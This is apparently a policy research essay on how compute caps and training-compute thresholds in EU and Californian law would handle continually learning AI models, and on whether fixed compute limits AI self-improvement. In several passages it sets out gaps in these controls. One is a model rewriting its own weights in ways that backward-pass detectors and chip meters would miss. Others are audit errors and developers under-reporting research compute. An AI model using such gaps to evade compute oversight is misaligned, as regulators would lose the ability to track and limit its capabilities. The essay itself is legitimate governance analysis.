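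Testing is getting harder even when models perform at their full ability. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Skilled people need days to prepare and try out a test with tasks that long, and a model that learns every five hours would change many times before the testers finished.

Some supporters of caps have also tried to make their caps hard to evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capability research that still works when companies relabel what they do. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. But they treat activities that need little computation as negligible, an assumption critics of compute caps reject. One training pass over a thousand examples a model wrote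 itself takes a chip about a minute. If many such passes can add up to a dangerous ability, a definition that ignores them will miss it.

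## What a cap would have to count when training never ends

A cap that adds up a model's small updates would need rules for which updates belong to the same model and what other computation to include in the total. The EU and California already have such rules, though passing the threshold in their laws only gives a developer more duties and doesn't limit further training.

### The EU's running total

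The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the explanatory recitals at the front of the law describes this as computation meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". On a strict reading, the computation a model uses to learn from its users after release doesn't count toward the total.

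The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) read the law more broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the same company, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". A company that expects to stay under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must still track the model's computation throughout its lifecycle. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

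In the EU, all the five-hour updates of the hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters would probably count toward one total. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could prefer the recital's narrower wording. MIRI's draft treaty leaves open whether such updates would be added together.

The duty to notify fits continual learning badly because it rests on the assumption that a company plans its training and reserves the chips in advance, and so knows the final compute total before it starts. A model that never stops learning has no final total, and a developer that means to update it forever knows on the first day that it will eventually pass any threshold. The Commission asks only whether a crossing is "reasonably likely", which avoids the absurd result of requiring every such developer to notify on that first day, but the developer would still have to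 forecast how much its customers will use the model.

Under a separate Commission test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary model that is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2,000 of the five-hour cycles, which would take nearly 14 months. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. The guidelines also refer to "the modification" in the singular and give no rule for adding up a long series. An insurer that retrained a model every night on its own server might therefore never take on a provider's duties for the changed model.

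Once a model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the EU relies less on counting compute. The company must assess and reduce serious risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Regulators can now at least challenge that decision. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

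### California's wording

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This wording is clearer than the European recital because it includes reinforcement learning, the method in Cursor's loop, and continues the count after release. Lawyers could still argue over whether a very small edit is "material".

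The law is weaker on changes made between counts. Kwon and Casper found no definition of which changes require a new disclosure before the next periodic report, and no independent check. The legislature did recognize the problem. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a list of factors for deciding whom and what the law should cover that includes "external verifiability".

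Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the computation used in pretraining. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining. Excluding a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. They thought remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome for such a small correction.

Under continual learning, later training is no longer too small to count. The hypothetical model's updates would pass 1% of its original training compute in under two weeks and 14% in about six months. Counting them also looks less burdensome when the program that updates the model can log the computation. But Heim and Koessler's other objection still seems right. The research linking compute to ability measured pretraining, and nobody has shown that a FLOP of later training adds the same amount of ability.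 Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A single total therefore adds up operations that may have very different effects.

### A billion tokens a day, or a trillion

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 1 billion new tokens every day. By the standard formula, which the Commission also recommends for many language models,

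6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁹ tokens = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1 billion tokens a day uses about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. At this rate, its updates would take about 46 years to add up to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 1 trillion tokens a day, they would take about 17 days. California's threshold is ten times higher, so reaching it would take about 460 years at the lower rate or about five and a half months at the higher one.

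If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the slow version needs about 17 chips and the fast one about 17,000. Cursor's loop, with billions of tokens per cycle, is much closer to the slow version.

What a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would do to these two models depends on the period it covers:

| Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on | 1 billion tokens a day | 1 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each daily update | Never reached | Never reached |
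| Each year | Never reached | Reached after 17 days |
| All updates over the model's lifetime | Reached after 46 years | Reached after 17 days |

A per-run cap doesn't limit total training compute if each day's update counts as a separate run. Even the fast model's daily update uses only 6% of the cap, and the count restarts the next day.

An annual limit would hold the model to an average of about 46 billion tokens a day, however long it kept learning. A regulator would probably want to apply the limit to any 365 days in a row, because one that reset on 1 January would let a developer do two years' worth of training in a short period around New Year. The slow model would use about 2% of the allowance each year, so an annual limit would never stop it, even though it would keep everything it learned.

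Only a lifetime limit eventually stops both models, and it does so rather arbitrarily. Much of the total would come from before release, since pretraining this model on 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model with slow updates would then reach the limit in four and a half years, and the one with fast updates in less than two days. After that, the model could not legally learn anything, even a harmless correction, and its developer would have a strong reason to replace it with a new model whose count started again. The total would also include training whose effects later updates had overwritten.

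Measurement error is another problem for a lifetime total. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, a 30% error equals the computation the slow model uses in almost 14 years of learning, so nobody could tell in which decade it had crossed the line. A regulator who cared about the updates would do better to ask for a separate count that started at release, so that errors in the pretraining estimate could not hide the computation used for updates.

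SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, suggests a possible compromise. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, explains that a model covered by the bill would have counted as a separate model once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a rule would give endless training a series of starting points, each of which could require a full set of tests. The threshold would have to be far lower, though, because the fast model would reach SB 1047's figure in 50 days but the slow one would take 137 years.

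Regulators may also move the threshold while a model is still learning. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure because tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews in a study for the Commission, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Raising the figure to 10²⁶ would shorten the list of models, but it would also let the slow model train for another four centuries before reaching the threshold.

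### What the total leaves out

The standard formula counts only the computation that changes the weights and leaves out the computation used to produce the training material. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. Suppose the slow model writes its own examples and keeps one token in ten. For each token it trains on, it performs 6 operations per parameter in training and 20 in generating the ten tokens. The total is more than four times what the formula gives, so the model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten and a half years instead of 46.

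The European Commission would count this writing, including the discarded nine-tenths, as long as the data are not publicly accessible. It generally wants companies to include all computation that contributed to a model's abilities. But it lists exceptions:

- generated data that anyone can access
- tests that don't improve the model
- experiments that improve it only through what people learned from them
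- the training of a larger model whose answers the new model learned from
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning

Most of these exceptions make compute easier to count. The exception for larger models is harder to defend, since a small model can get much of its ability from a larger one. Aguirre's definition would include all of the larger model's training.

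Google's sleep framework trains copies of a model to test examples the model has written. By the Commission's general rule, this computation should count, because the framework uses the copies' scores to train the model to write better examples. The case is hard to classify because the copies resemble auxiliary models or discarded experiments, which a company may leave out. This computation could easily be the largest part of the total.

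External memory is a separate problem because a count of training compute covers the model but not the notes stored outside it. Two companies could run identical models, one with an empty folder and the other with three years of notes, and both would report the same training compute. Reasoning models have already weakened the link between training compute and ability. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* notes that on certain tests, extra computation before answering helped as much as ten times the training would have. A regulator could add the computation spent on writing notes, but that would measure only how much the system wrote, and the better models in Anthropic's Pokémon experiment wrote less.

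### When customers' sessions become training data

Customer use is the hardest computation to classify, because in a loop like Cursor's the same computation serves a programmer and produces training data. The Commission's guidelines could support counting it, because the model's replies are generated data that the public can't access. They could also support leaving it out, because the recital refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the intention at the time was to answer a programmer. The total depends heavily on which reading is right. In the imaginary cycle, generating the 5 billion tokens of sessions adds a third to the computation of training on them. If the developer picked those sessions from 50 billion tokens of use and the discarded ones also counted, customer use would take more than three times as much computation as the training. The gap could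 be far larger for a popular service. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that all the use of a model can take several orders of magnitude more computation than its training.

The AI Futures Project's rule against training on customer data would avoid the question of what a cap should count. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that companies obeyed the rule, though the group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

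A ban is easier to enforce than a count, because an auditor needs to find only one training run on customers' records to establish a violation, without estimating anything. But it would prohibit one of the main forms of continual learning, because a loop like Cursor's can train only on customers' sessions. A company could still train on examples the model wrote for itself, within its research allowance, and customers could still keep notes. The rule would therefore shift learning from large, visible updates to these two methods, which take the least computation.

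The ban might also make models less safe. Developers discover many faults only when the public uses a model. Read literally, the ban would stop a company that saw users getting dangerous advice from training the model on those conversations to refuse next time. The company would have to write new examples of the same fault. An exception for safety training seems sensible, but auditors would then have to judge what the training was for, and the ban was meant to make that unnecessary.

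### Auditing a whole company

A cap could also let companies train on customers' sessions and count the computation as research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed an accounting system that could do this. It would track all of a company's computation, whichever model it went into, so nobody would need to decide where one training run ends and the next begins.

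The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a job that runs a model, the entry also records the model, the number of tokens processed and whether the result is used in training. It includes the transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. When an AI agent starts a research job, the entry identifies the agent, so an auditor can trace a chain of work that no employee started directly.

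The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgement. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments, preparing data, training, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. A research agent's notes would therefore count as capabilities work, but if a customer's agent filled a folder with advice for its own later use, the company would record only service to a customer.

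Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the result in a report that an outside auditor verifies. The report explains the method, estimates the error, lists the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that aren't capabilities work. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or a specific law as soon as possible.

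In the paper's example of a company under no restrictions, 64% of computation goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to serving customers in sessions that are later used for training. The paper's summary puts capabilities research at 66%, so it apparently counts those sessions as research. Under a cap, a company could still train on customer sessions, but they would use up its research allowance. In the paper's example of a capped company, research takes 20% of computation and customers 51%. If a tenth of the customer sessions were used for training, about 5 percentage points would move to research, a quarter of the research allowance. If all of them were, research would reach 71%. The company would have to choose carefully which sessions to train on, which seems a reasonable thing for a cap to encourage.

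A company may serve a customer in March and decide in June to train on the session. Its March report would then be wrong, though nobody had lied, and the company would have to correct it or count the computation in June. Either approach could work if the rule were set in advance.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme could verify a slowdown if companies had a strong reason to cheat. They list several kinds of error: work put in the wrong category, computation done outside the company, deception by executives, and staff hiding things from the leadership. Some errors can happen without deliberate lying, because people who have to meet a target tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure.

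Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the cap. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computation, a company that reported using 20% for research might really be using 26%. That would still slow research a lot compared with 66%. But the AI Futures Project's quotas leave only 5% for capabilities research, so the possible error would be larger than the allowance.

Six percent is also a lot of computation in absolute terms. For a company with 100,000 chips, it is 6,000 chips, enough to run 48 of the imaginary five-hour loops at once. In a year those chips could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold. An audit of this quality would be good enough to enforce a cap on a company's research share, but not to show that a particular model had stayed below a fixed ceiling.

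### SB 27 and the choice of unit

A more basic problem with the research compute cap in California's SB 27 is that it counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues call the result gameable and unfair. Companies could report different shares for the same work, and those with a wider mix of chips would have more room to choose a favourable method.

Even honest companies would count computation differently, because operations vary in how much work they involve. Chips can store numbers with more or fewer digits, and they calculate faster with fewer. The European Commission's guidelines put an H100's top speed at 989 trillion operations per second, while MIRI's draft treaty assumes about twice that in a less precise format. Suppose a company devotes half its H100s to research in the more precise format and half to customers in the less precise one,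 and keeps them equally busy. Research then takes 50% of the company's computation measured in chip-hours, but about 33% measured in operations. If the law capped research at 40%, the company would break it only if the cap counted chip-hours.

The EU tells companies to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. This gives everyone the same rule, but it doesn't make the operations equivalent. Comparing different chip designs is harder still. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the usual figures describe a chip's theoretical maximum rather than its actual performance, and that they become less comparable as designs diverge. No official European standard is on the way either, since the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

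California's legislature could remove much of the problem by prescribing one method before the cap takes effect. Dean and Larsen's chip-hours seem a better unit than operations for a cap on shares, since a company can't use the same hour of a chip twice. Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish the ratios used to convert hours on one chip into hours on another. Somebody still has to choose those ratios, and a new chip might be twice as fast as an old one at training but four times as fast at serving customers.

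A common unit would make the cap fairer between companies, but it would do little to help detect a small learning loop. In the example above, the choice of unit changed the research share by 17 percentage points, while a five-hour loop on 125 of a company's 100,000 chips accounts for only an eighth of a percentage point.

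## How much a system can improve without more compute

Failing to detect a learning loop on 125 chips is a serious failure only if so few chips can make a system much more capable. That depends on what happens when computing power stops growing. Progress might stop at some level or slow down, or better methods might make up for the lack of additional chips.

Most of the debate is about AI that does AI research. To find better methods, a company needs research effort (the thinking done by people and AI systems) and compute for experiments. Once AI can do the thinking, research effort can grow enormously without more chips. How much this speeds up research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

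### Replacing experiments with thought

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company doing the same research as cheaply as possible will use about σ% more compute per researcher. A bakery with a full oven has a low elasticity, because hiring more bakers hardly increases its bread output.

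A common formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs, is

research output = (½ × computeʳ + ½ × effortʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Compute, effort and output all start at 1. Effort then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, the bracket comes to 0.505, and output is 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 2. If σ is 2, then r is ½, the bracket comes to 5.5, and output is 5.5², or about 30.

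| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the effort, same compute | 100 times the effort, half the compute | Unlimited effort, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | No limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, output has a maximum, no matter how much thinking is added. This maximum also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 10 instead of 2 if compute had a weight of one-tenth.

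Halving the compute for experiments cuts output by half in the first row and by 5% in the last. But a research compute cap like the one in SB 27 also counts the compute used to run AI researchers. If a cap halves both experiment compute and the amount of thinking AI researchers do, output halves at every elasticity. This is a good reason to cap all research compute together, although AI researchers could still come to need less compute and so do more thinking within the same cap.

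Research output in this formula is a rate, so a company whose research has reached its maximum rate still makes discoveries. Even a low elasticity therefore does not by itself set a limit on what AI can eventually do.

### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do everything a human researcher does while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their model is

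rate of improvement in *A* = θ × A^φ × F^λ

*A* is the quality of the company's methods, *F* is research output from the formula above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether discoveries get easier or harder as methods improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Better methods let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort grows with *A*.

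If the elasticity is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the fixed number of chips limits *F*, and growth becomes explosive only when φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because growth would then have been explosive even with a constant number of human researchers.

Progress can still be considerable without an explosion. Suppose φ is 0.5, research stays at its maximum speed, and methods are at first improving by 100% a year. They would be 36 times as good after ten years and 121 times as good after twenty. The yearly rate of improvement would fall to about 17% by the tenth year but never reach zero.

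Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which would make compute easy to replace.

The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. Counting experiments instead of raw compute gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

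The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though that version was meant to study this number. The first version has better data but doesn't account for the growing size of experiments.

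### The argument that compute may not be a bottleneck

Economists' estimates for other industries mostly support the view that limited compute would hold back progress. Tom Davidson discusses them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. The estimates imply elasticities of substitution between about 0.45 and 0.87, so unlimited research effort would speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. The estimate for American manufacturing, about 0.7, implies a maximum speed-up of 6 times.

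Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research effort by thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster too. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight people who work on AI was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

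Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If methods become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of those than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet methods kept improving.

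That is his best evidence, but it comes from a decade in which total compute grew enormously. Researchers could run fewer experiments near the largest size but many more at every smaller size. A cap would stop that growth, so the record doesn't show how methods improve when total compute is fixed.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value matters more as research effort grows. With 100 times the effort, research would go 6 to 10 times as fast. With 100,000 times the effort, it would go about 20 times as fast at the lower value and 316 times as fast at the upper one. He therefore expects compute to limit a rapid takeoff mainly in its later stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods) could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

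Research could first run into a different bottleneck, the tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let AI researchers run on less compute from those that let them do tasks only people could do before. Because research tasks depend on each other, a company with a million coding agents would still have to wait for its employees if only people could choose the experiments. Greater efficiency on fixed chips would then speed up research only until the human tasks held it back. The paper's model leaves out most other uses of compute in research, including experiments, so it doesn't answer Davidson's question.

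### What a power cap would rule out

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to state when improvement could run away, using things that companies already measure, such as electricity use and test scores. Their basic case is

speed of improvement = a × I^p

where *I* is the system's ability, *a* is a constant, and *p* measures how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If *p* is greater than 1, ability reaches infinity within a finite time,

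T = I₀^(1−p) ÷ (a × (p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting level. With a starting level of 1, *a* equal to 0.5 per year and *p* equal to 2, this takes two years. Nothing can really become infinitely capable, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Ability is then 148 times its starting level after ten years, but it never becomes infinite.

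A cap on power limits computation because every operation uses energy. The paper's scaling relation shows how such a cap might prevent runaway growth. Suppose compute and the efficiency of methods both grow in proportion to ability, and their returns have exponents of 0.4 and 0.8. These add up to a *p* of 1.2, which is enough for runaway growth. A power cap that held compute fixed would remove the 0.4 and leave 0.8, which is too low. But if the exponent for efficiency were 1.1, growth could run away even under the cap.

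Jafari and colleagues also derive limits from memory, cooling and physics, and say that power caps and throttling could guarantee no runaway growth. That guarantee requires an upper limit on how much a system can improve on a given power supply. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second uses about 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, hundreds of millions of times as much. An operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but it still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

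Ruling out infinite growth is also of limited use to a regulator, because exponential growth still reaches any dangerous level eventually. In practice, the timing matters more. A power cap is useful if it lowers *a* enough to delay a dangerous level by years, even when *p* was never above 1.

### A limit that comes from data

A self-improving system could also run out of evidence about which changes are real improvements. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a program that learns to label points on a line as positive or negative. The program fits a curve to do this, and it can choose a more complicated curve whenever that seems to help.

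A curve of degree *d* can fit any labels on any *d* + 1 points. With 100 examples, a curve of degree 99 can match every label, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Each step towards the more complicated curve looks like an improvement, but a perfect score on the examples is no evidence that the program will label the next point correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a standard guarantee that it can learn from a limited number of examples if and only if the complexity of everything it could turn itself into has a fixed limit. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the system's complexity below a limit that depends on how many examples it has.

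This limit would apply however many chips a system had, because the proof concerns the number of examples, not the running time. A model that edits a fixed number of weights stays within a bound, although the bound may be too loose to be useful for a large model. Wang and colleagues list searchable memory among the things that can enlarge what a system represents. A system with a folder of notes that grows forever might therefore exceed any bound, even if no one trains the model.

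But large neural networks often learn well without the guarantee, which has to hold for every possible pattern in the data, including the most awkward ones. The theorem also assumes all the data come from one unchanging source. A product like Cursor's gets new evidence from its users every day, so a shortage of data should limit it less than a model practising alone.

Another Forethought article argues that the need for data won't prevent rapid progress, because better software reaches the same ability with less data as well as less compute. An AI could work inside a data centre to develop a more efficient way to learn, and then use it on real tasks. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less plausible for work whose results take months to appear.

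### A model that rewrote its own weights

SEAL and Google's sleep framework changed weights by training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its own weights by writing code. They used versions of Qwen3.5, a family of models with published weights, that had 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The model received its graded answers to practice math problems, examined its weights and internal activity, and wrote Python code to change the weights. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits. The software blocked every calculation that ordinary training relies on.

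In the main experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model had eight sessions of up to three hours each. Fan and colleagues report that the sessions that produced the largest gains each ran on a single chip. Before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not otherwise use.

It ended five sessions without submitting anything. The researchers tested the other three edits on 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each. They had set the test in advance, and the original and edited versions answered with the same random seeds. The original model got 57.2% right. The three edits raised that by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the smallest gain could easily have been chance.

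The 6.6-point gain is the best of eight results, and the average over all sessions is 1.4 points. A developer might not have picked the best edit, because in the check before submission, the edit that later gained 4.0 points looked much better than the other two.

The best edit simply raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 of the model's layers, which makes those layers forget faster, according to the model's own explanation. The share of answers that ran out of space before reaching a conclusion fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from finishing problems the model could already solve. The model found and repaired a fault, which is impressive, but there is little sign that it learned any new mathematics. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show one improvement building on another.

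As a control, the researchers tested whether the model could repair a fault with a known cause. They took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one block of weights with random noise, after which the copy answered nothing correctly. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found the right block and limited the extreme values in it, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model on the same problems.

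The smaller models all failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model never made an edit. The 4-billion one scored zero in its own tests after its changes and withdrew them, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They may be right, but each smaller model had only one session per task, and the 27-billion one also decided to withdraw its edit when it had the same limit on answer length as the smaller models.

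The model first succeeded when the researchers cut the maximum answer length from 16,384 tokens to 4,096. Shorter answers made each test faster, so the model could try more edits and base them on more examples. Compute therefore still limited what the model could discover, though the amount involved was very small.

If the chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for three hours, a session would take at most 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/200 of the hypothetical five-hour training cycle. The standard formula for training compute would give zero, because the model trained on no tokens. A detector that looks for the backward pass would miss the session, because the method uses only forward passes. A meter on the chip would count the computation but could not distinguish it from serving customers. Of the hardware designs, only a chip with fixed weights would clearly prevent this kind of learning.

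### Similar pretraining, different ability

o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. Lorica attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning after pretraining, since the two models' pretraining losses were roughly the same. The scores appear to come from Epoch AI's capabilities index. If so, the gap is large. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years.

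A limit on pretraining would therefore have missed most of the difference. But o3's improvement also took compute, because reinforcement learning requires it and a reasoning model uses more of it on every answer. The comparison is strong evidence against capping pretraining alone, but much weaker evidence against a cap that counts all training and use.

The same caution applies to Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he added that many took far less, and that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. This is surprising because Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, in 2025 that future models would be much bigger than Sonnet 3.7, which it said was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

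The models evidently improved a great deal without the increase in training compute one might have expected. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would have stopped few of them. MIRI's proposed ceiling is a hundred times lower, and McCandlish's statement doesn't show how many would have stayed under it.

His figure also covers only single training runs, leaving out the experiments that led to the methods and probably the compute used by any older models that helped with the research. A company can use less compute per model while using more in total. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and therefore thinks compute alone is a poor measure for pacing it. This is a good objection to a ceiling on training runs but a weaker one to a cap on all research compute, because companies need compute to find efficiency gains.

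### Getting more from each experiment

The amount of compute a researcher needs depends partly on how well they choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. For each problem, a researcher had 40 hours of computation on one H100. Researchers only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI model wrote everyone's code, so that their programming skill could not affect the outcome.

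One study tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two people on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If an AI matched that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, its compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 because results varied greatly between problems.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If this continued and also held for research at full scale, a company that had to cut its research from 66% of its computation to 5% would make up the loss in about 11 months. A fixed quota would therefore delay the company by about a year, and a regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the quota.

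There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect. The study's problems have quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers for both models they tested fell by roughly half. Their budget also allowed only one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip, which is not quite equivalent to needing half as many chips.

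The budget also left out the AI researcher's own thinking. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the study's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the chip cost $100, so most of the money apparently went to the AI agents. One version of an older model that had to keep thinking between experiments cost 53% more and had a multiplier about 1.4 times as high, though the higher multiplier could have been chance. Some of the compute saved on experiments is therefore used for inference instead, which a cap like SB 27's would count.

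Measured by their final scores after the full 40 hours, models have doubled their performance relative to the experts about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Their speed at matching a good human result is improving much faster than their ability to surpass it. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with at least one component that does not appear in the literature, and found none in 540 of the models' official submissions or in the human experts' submissions. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for a new idea to improve results, in which case compute limits how far a researcher can get even when each experiment is well chosen.

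### Evidence that compute still matters

All of this progress happened while the supply of chips was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that this makes past progress a poor guide to progress under a cap, because when methods and compute improve together, researchers may credit methods with gains that needed the extra compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so researchers limited to small runs might have thought it hardly worth using.

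Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This might be an early sign that AI-assisted research is accelerating. But OpenAI's compute wasn't held fixed, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the acceleration would continue under a compute cap.

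China is closer to a test of compute limits, because the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips there since 2022. Epoch AI finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the best hacking ability of any model with published weights, about equal to that of the leading closed models six to seven months earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates the overall American lead at four to eight months. So far, Chinese models have lagged under the chip restrictions, but there is no sign of a level they can't pass.

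The delay can also be used to roughly estimate the disadvantage in effective compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the leaders' computing power grows 2.5 times, their effective compute grows 7.5 times a year. A lag of six to seven months then means having about a third as much effective compute as the leaders. Chinese laboratories with less than a third of the leaders' chips must have reached that level partly by other means.

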